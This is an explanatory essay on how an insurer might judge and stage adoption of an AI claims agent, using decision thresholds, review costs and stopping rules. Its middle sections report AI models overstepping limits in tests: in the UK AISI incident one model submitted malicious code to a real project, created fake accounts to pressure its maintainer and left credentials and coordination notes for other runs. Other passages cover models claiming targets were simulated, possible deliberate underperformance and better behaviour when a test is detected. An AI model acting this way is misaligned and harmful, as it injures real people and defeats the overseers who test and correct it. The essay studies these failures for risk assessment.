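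Suppose a second AI system, which knows exactly which of the claims agent's outputs are failures, tells the insurer which outputs to adopt. At a failure rate of 0.8% and a c of 100, G is 0.992 and L is 0.8, so the second system must be at least 55% likely to be honest for its advice to be worth following. If c is 1,000, L rises to 8 and the threshold to 89%. The threshold is lowest, at 50%, when c is 124, the break-even cost. Advice of uncertain honesty is most useful when adopting and rejecting the outputs would otherwise have about the same expected value. For the same reason, Fudenberg and Liang would delegate the most evenly balanced groups first.

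### Whether a hostile system is a useful worst case

The two models suit different decisions. Fudenberg and Liang assume that nobody knows the probability of misalignment or how the system's information relates to outcomes, but that the user controls the inputs and the number of people treated. Dworczak and Smolin assume that the user knows the probability of honesty and how well informed the adviser is, but controls only their own response. Fudenberg and Liang's model is therefore closer to the case of an agent that settles claims without review, and Dworczak and Smolin's to that of a system that advises a claims handler.

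Neither model is enough to determine how far the insurer should trust its agent. The Hurwicz weight reflects how optimistic or pessimistic the insurer is, and the insurer can't use tests to estimate the probability that the agent is honest if a dishonest agent would also behave well in them.

Both models assume that a misaligned system is fully hostile, so the resulting guarantee holds for any kind of misalignment, including kinds nobody has thought of. The guarantee is also useful when the insurer can cap the damage. If an agent can pay at most $500 per claim and has no access to medical files, the insurer can calculate what a hostile agent could cost it and may find that it can afford the loss.

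Without such a cap, the assumption nearly always leads to a decision not to adopt. When c is 100, a hostile agent that fails on every claim loses 100 units each time, while the tested agent gains 0.19, so adopting is worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below about one in 520. If a misaligned agent instead wrongly refuses only the most difficult tenth of claims, it loses an average of 9.1 units per claim, and adopting is worthwhile if the chance of misalignment is below about 2%. The evidence of alignment needed therefore depends heavily on how a misaligned agent is assumed to behave, and Fudenberg and Liang list partial alignment as a question for later work.

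Treating adoption as a one-off decision can also make the wrong kind of hostile agent look worst. If an agent failed on every claim, staff would probably notice, and stopping it after 100 claims would limit the loss to 10,000 units. An agent that failed on 2% of claims without anyone noticing would do much less harm per claim but lose about 102,000 units over 100,000 claims, ten times as much. The insurer should use the fully hostile case to decide which permissions to withhold, and a more specific failure that is harder to notice to decide whether the agent is worth having.

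### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers face the same difficulty when they judge their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents a chain of claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which includes behaving worse outside tests. It acknowledges as a limitation that its models may notice evaluations more often than it believes.

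In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

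One advantage of arguing from limited capabilities is that if a model can't carry out a catastrophic attack, it doesn't matter whether it would behave differently outside a test. But the argument still depends on capability tests, in which a model could deliberately underperform, and it becomes weaker as models improve. It is also little use to an insurer, because an agent needs no unusual ability to send a medical file to the wrong person.

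Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about how the models behave. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

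In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They had run the challenge 122 times across several models, and an agent took such action in 10 of those runs.

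Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The Institute says no real-world harm resulted.

If the runs were independent, the Wilson method would put the rate of such behaviour in this set-up between about 11% and 35%. But iTnews, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, reports that an agent in one run left its account details in a public place for agents in other runs to use, and later left instructions on how to coordinate. The 43 runs may therefore amount to fewer than 43 independent observations. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where customers don't usually ask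 for a hacking challenge and the safeguards are on.

The Institute then investigated why the model had behaved this way (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers recreated the evaluation in simulation, studied the model's actions and written reasoning, and separately asked it what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

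A model may also behave worse in a test than in use if it believes the situation is simulated, as a person might in a video game. If that explained the attacks, telling the model that the target was real should have reduced them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the replays, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Either the model didn't believe the statement, or its belief made little difference to its actions. Because the replays were also simulations, they can't fully separate these explanations.

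Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that invents reasons to think its targets are simulated could do the same in use. The results also suggest that an insurer shouldn't rely on asking its agent whether disclosing a medical file would be wrong, because the agent may answer correctly and still disclose the file.

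Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

A model that attacks less often in tests may be no safer in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model attacks in 20% of replays and a new one in 5%. If training made the new model safer, it might also attack in 5% of similar real situations. But if it holds back whenever it detects a test, and it detects three-quarters of them, it must attack in 20% of the tests it doesn't detect to produce the same 5%.

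Evaluators could compare runs in which the model's output mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison would be imperfect, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the runs that look most artificial may also differ in difficulty. Evaluators could instead randomly vary how realistic the same scenario is. If attacks become more common as the scenario becomes more realistic, good results in artificial tests deserve less weight.

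UK AISI separately tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. AISI urges caution about such results because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

In its assessment of the July incident, Anthropic examined the nine transcripts and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Transcripts can show what an agent did and what reasons it wrote down, but not how often it would act the same way elsewhere. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings, so its criticism of its own model is more persuasive than any reassurance.

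Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

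The search is good evidence that intrusions this serious were rare in those transcripts, but weaker evidence about subtler misconduct, which a model reviewing another version of itself might overlook. It also can't give a rate for customers' use, because most of the transcripts came from tests and training. Because of the configuration error, the insurer should check that payments really are simulated before it tells an agent so.

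## Adopting part of the output and widening use in stages

An insurer that doubts how its agent will behave in use can still adopt some of the agent's work. It can let only the safest outputs take effect and leave the rest to staff, or start with a few claims and add more as the record grows. Minimax regret can also favour splitting the claims, but that split only balances two possible regrets, whereas filtering uses information about individual outputs and staging uses the results so far.

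### Acting only on outputs that are likely to be good

Suppose one output has probability r of being good. Adopting it gains 1 with probability r and loses c otherwise, so adopting pays when:

r − (1 − r) × c > 0

r > c/(1 + c)

This is the treatment threshold from medicine, applied to each output instead of to the agent's average. The threshold is 90.9% when c is 10, 99.0% when c is 100 and 99.5% when c is 200. Managers who agree only that c lies between 10 and 200 can therefore adopt every output above 99.5% and reject every output below 90.9%, so their disagreement about c affects only the outputs in between.

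C. K. Chow published a general form of this rule in 1970. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) notes that with two possible answers, Chow's rule abstains only when the threshold is above one half. The likelier answer is always at least 50% likely to be right, so for a choice such as paying or refusing, abstaining can help only if the loss from a failure exceeds the gain from a good output.

Even a crude filter can change the decision. Suppose again that 95% of claims are simple, with a failure rate of 0.4%, and 5% involve several vehicles, with a failure rate of 8.4%. The insurer can adopt only the simple ones:

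| Failure cost | Adopt every claim | Adopt only simple claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.91 | +0.91 |
| 100 | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| 200 | −0.61 | +0.19 |

The filter loses almost no benefit when c is low, and with it adoption gives a net gain across the whole range of c, so it is the better choice even under maximin. But the 0.4% failure rate also comes from a finite test. Four failures in 950 simple claims are compatible with a true rate of 0.96%. At that rate, adopting the simple claims breaks even at a c of about 103.

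### Confidence that separates right from wrong

To filter within a type of claim, the insurer needs a probability for each output, and good outputs have to score higher than bad ones. An agent that reports 99.2% confidence on every claim may be perfectly calibrated, but a filter based on that confidence would adopt either every output or none. For most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, confidence scores distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

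Stating the threshold in the prompt does not solve this. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right accurately. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on hard factual questions and included the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored worse than if they had never answered when the penalty was equivalent to a c of 3 or 9. Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed, though this method catches only errors that vary between runs.

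Models may also abstain for reasons unrelated to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Moon then told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Larger models respond more to the threshold, but not necessarily in the right proportion. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a statistical model of abstention in which one extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the stated threshold.

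The insurer can instead apply the threshold in its own software. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used graded examples to convert the reply into a probability. With this method, raising the threshold can't lead to more answers. But when the graded examples came from one set of trivia questions and the test from another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than the "I abstain" line. An insurer should therefore fit the conversion on its own claims and check the result. By the rule of three, the insurer needs about 300 graded outputs above the threshold, with no failures, to show that such outputs fail less than 1% of the time.

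Another approach is to ignore a model's stated confidence. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) recommend accepting its statements only on evidence that fixed rules can check, such as a quotation that appears word for word in the source document. A claims agent could quote the policy clause behind each payment, and a program could confirm that the clause exists, but not that the agent had interpreted it correctly.

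### Acting, asking or refusing

A filter can have a middle option between adopting an output and rejecting it, which is to ask a person. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, works this out for robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. Derner assigns these losses:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
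|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability r, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − r) for executing it, r + 2(1 − r) for asking, and 4r for refusing. The robot should execute if r is above 18/19, or 94.7%, refuse if r is below 40%, and ask in between. If it could not ask, it should execute if r is above 83.3% and refuse if r is below that, so the option of asking raises the threshold for executing and lowers the threshold for refusing.

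Raising the loss from an unsafe action to 100 moves the upper threshold to 99.0% and leaves the lower one at 40%. The robot then asks more questions but doesn't refuse more often. Derner also proves that asking is the best choice only if the loss from asking plus the expected loss from the decision that follows the answer is less than the expected loss from the best immediate action.

CATWAY estimates the four probabilities from ten sampled answers and the model's ratings of ambiguity, impossibility and risk. A regression fitted on 432 labelled household instructions combines these inputs. The ratings are necessary because the ten answers were unanimous on 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model and its settings.

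When the gate uses only votes, its behaviour depends on the probability it assigns to a unanimous vote being right. Under these losses, it executes an instruction that all ten answers call clear only if that probability is above about 89.3%. For one version of Google's Gemma 4, the fitted probability was about 88.6%, so the gate asked about all 42 instructions that the model unanimously called clear in two new settings, even though all 42 were clear.

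On household instructions, Derner found an average loss of 0.28 per instruction for CATWAY, 0.57 for a prompt that stated the losses and 0.83 for a prompt that simply asked for a decision. CATWAY executed fewer of the clear instructions than the simple prompt did, 72% against 92%. In new settings its advantage was smaller, and simpler gates fitted on the same data did about as well.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in tests with each of six model configurations, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of executing them is 2.1% per configuration. The simple prompt executed only one unsafe instruction in 852 attempts, so these results don't show that CATWAY is safer. The tests used text and scripted replies, with no working robots.

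### What review costs and what reviewers miss

For the insurer, asking a person means having a claims handler review the agent's output. Let f be the probability that this output is a failure, k the cost of a review and s the share of failures that reviewers catch. A caught failure goes back to staff and counts as zero. If reviewers approve every good output, then:

value of review = (1 − f) − k − f × (1 − s) × c

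Suppose c is 100, a review takes half the staff time that a good output saves, and reviewers catch 80% of failures. The insurer should adopt an output without review if f is below 0.63%, review it if f is between 0.63% and 2.4%, and leave the claim to staff if f is higher. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, review is never the best option, because it beats adopting without review only when f is above 1%, and above that rate the insurer does better to leave the claim to staff.

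The insurer can measure s by planting known errors among the outputs. At the agent's average failure rate of 0.8%, reviewing every claim beats adopting every claim only if reviewers catch at least 62.5% of failures. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% lower bound is just under 60%, so 20 errors are too few to show that reviewers meet the threshold.

Reviewers may pay least attention where the system seems most certain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked about 1,500 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each one. People spent an average of 47 seconds per statement, but about 40% less time when GPT-4o was certain than when its probability was 50%. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than if they had followed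 it. At 50%, where following it would be a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to automate the cases where the AI system was confident and give people the rest. They predicted that this policy would be right 75.1% of the time, against 73.3% for the AI system alone and 73.5% for people who saw its assessments on every case. A second experiment confirmed the predictions to within 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the system's assessments on the uncertain cases added only 0.3 percentage points. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best mix of automated and human decisions would barely improve on full automation.

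These policies maximise accuracy, so they count every error equally. The insurer shouldn't copy the 69% cutoff, because when c is 100, an output with a 31% chance of failure loses about 30 units on average. But the drop in effort is a concern for any review process, because confident mistakes are most likely to get past both the filter and the reviewer.

### Combining two judgements

A person can also use the system's output as a second opinion. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when this is guaranteed to help someone who doesn't know how accurate the system is. For example, a claims handler and the system might each estimate the costs of a series of repairs. The handler can see how the two sets of estimates relate, but not how closely the system's estimates follow the true costs.

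If the handler knew that too, the agent's estimate would help whenever it carried any new information. Byun and Wilder show that even if the handler doesn't know it, the estimate helps if the agent's estimates rise with the true costs by at least a known minimum amount and the agent's errors are not positively correlated with the handler's.

The method takes the part of the agent's estimate that the handler's estimate doesn't predict and moves the handler's figure a small step in that direction. This step can go the wrong way if the two estimates share errors. For example, if both tend to overprice the same old cars, the agent's estimates may follow the handler's mistakes more closely than they follow the cars' true values.

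Some positive correlation is tolerable if the handler is inaccurate enough. Let δ be the smallest plausible covariance between the agent's estimates and the true costs, and γ the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors. After rescaling the handler's estimates to predict the true costs as well as possible, improvement is guaranteed only if:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in true costs that the handler fails to predict)

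If the handler's estimates leave 25% of the variation unexplained, γ must be below a quarter of δ, and if they leave only 5% unexplained, it must be below a twentieth. The limit on using an agent with similar blind spots is therefore stricter for a better handler. Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, where the combined rule overrides the person only if doing so would be right on average for every accuracy the system might plausibly have.

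They then compared forecasts by people and by language models. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on a set of social science experiments. Prompting the models to reason differently turned a positive correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts, and in that attempt the combined error was about 6% lower than the person's. The guarantee also assumes that people apply the combining rule exactly, but participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues relied too heavily on their own information.

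### Seeing where a system is reliable

In Gans's model of uneven competence, a user gains from knowing which tasks a system handles well. A user who tolerates an error of up to 1/(4λ) loses a third of a unit per task by adopting the system blindly. If the same user could see the expected error on each task and used the system only where that error was tolerable, they would use it for about half of the tasks and, according to the paper's formulas, gain about 0.26 units per task. This gain is positive however poor the system is on average, because some tasks always lie close to something it has mastered.

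Most users have to learn from experience where the system is reliable, and caution can prevent them from learning it. Suppose a user relies on the system only where past results show that it is safe, and learns only from the tasks on which it is used. If a new version becomes good at something else, the user never finds out. Gans calls this the abstention trap and proves that such improvements have no value until the user tries the system outside the area where it is already known to be safe.

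An adopter can use the system on tasks at the edge of the safe area, where good results also give some evidence about neighbouring tasks. The insurer can more safely run the agent on multi-vehicle claims that staff are settling anyway and compare the results, without acting on the agent's output. This takes only computing and grading time, but it won't show how claimants would respond to the agent's decisions.

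### How large the next stage can be

Staged use limits the loss while the insurer learns how the agent handles live claims. Suppose a revised agent settles 1,000 test claims without a serious failure, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000. The managers agree that c is at most 200, and they allow an expected loss from failures of 60 units in the next stage. The number of claims, m, must then satisfy:

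m × (3/1,000) × 200 ≤ 60

m ≤ 100

At this bound, adopting breaks even when c is about 332, so it is already worthwhile at every value of c the managers consider plausible. The loss budget protects the insurer against risks the bound leaves out, mainly that live claims may differ from test claims.

The budget limits the expected loss, not the actual loss. If the failure rate is 0.3%, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 100 claims, and that failure could cost 200 units. An insurer that cannot afford to lose more than 60 units should not adopt even one output.

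If the stage ends without a failure, the record grows to 1,100 claims and the next stage can cover 110. One failure would raise the bound to 0.43% and cut the next stage to about 70. This calculation counts test claims and live claims equally. The 100 live claims alone show only that the failure rate is below 3%, which would justify a next stage of ten claims. The insurer can start pooling the two records once minor errors, which are more common, turn out to be about as frequent in live use as in the test.

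### Repeated checks and stopping rules

An ordinary 95% bound assumes that the insurer fixes the sample size in advance and checks the results only once. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1%, and the insurer will adopt it only if the upper bound on that rate is below 1%. To pass after 299 claims, the agent must have no failures, and the chance of that is 5%. If the insurer also checks after 473 claims, when one failure is allowed, the chance of passing at least one check rises to 7.6%. With enough checks, the agent is certain to pass.

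A simple remedy is to apply the Bonferroni correction to the planned checks. For ten stages, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, which raises it from 3/n to 5.3/n and shrinks the first stage from 100 claims to about 57.

Statisticians have also developed bounds that allow any number of checks. One version works like a bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more. The insurer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 after each good output and by 0.2 after each failure. If the true rate is 1%, the expected score stays the same, and if the rate is higher, the expected score falls. In either case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the insurer checks. With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 373 claims, compared with 299 for the single fixed test, and each failure adds 200 claims to that number.

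The insurer should also set the conditions for stopping before the stage begins, because managers who have announced a launch will find reasons to continue. Pausing at the first serious failure limits the loss to about one failure if somebody notices it immediately. If the complaint arrives only after another 500 claims and the true failure rate is 1.2%, about six more failures will happen first, costing up to 1,200 units.

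A pause shouldn't automatically end the project. An agent that fails once in 1,000 claims still gains 0.8 units per claim on average when c is 200, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 claims. The first failure should lead to an investigation, and the agent should be withdrawn only if its failure rate exceeds a separate limit.

Stopping is useful only if the insurer still has enough trained staff to take over the claims, and keeping them delays part of the saving. The insurer can also make individual outputs easier to reverse, for example by holding each payment for two days before releasing it. This lowers both c and the number of failures that take effect.

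### Where staging fails

A small stage limits how many failures occur, but not how much harm each one can do. If the agent can reach the whole customer database, an error on its first live claim could expose 30,000 medical files. The insurer has to prevent this by restricting the agent's access.

Staging also assumes that the agent stays the same. An update can improve average performance and still introduce a new fault, although Gans assumes that updates never make any task worse. If the vendor changes the model every month and the insurer adopts 200 outputs a month, each version's live record is too short to bring the bound below about 1.5%. The insurer could ask the vendor to keep one version available for longer. Otherwise, it should rerun the old tests after each update and return to a smaller stage.

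Some failures appear only at scale. Once the agent settles thousands of claims, claimants may learn which wording gets a doubtful claim paid and share it. Reviewers can also run out of time. If they check a tenth of the outputs at five minutes each, 100 claims a day take 50 minutes of reviewers' time and 5,000 take about 42 hours.

A stage that is short or confined to one branch may also miss the conditions that make many claims fail at once, such as a major storm or a new claim form. The insurer can reduce this risk by spreading each stage over several months and branches. This won't help if the agent behaves well only while people are watching it closely, because it would pass every early stage and fail once supervision relaxed.
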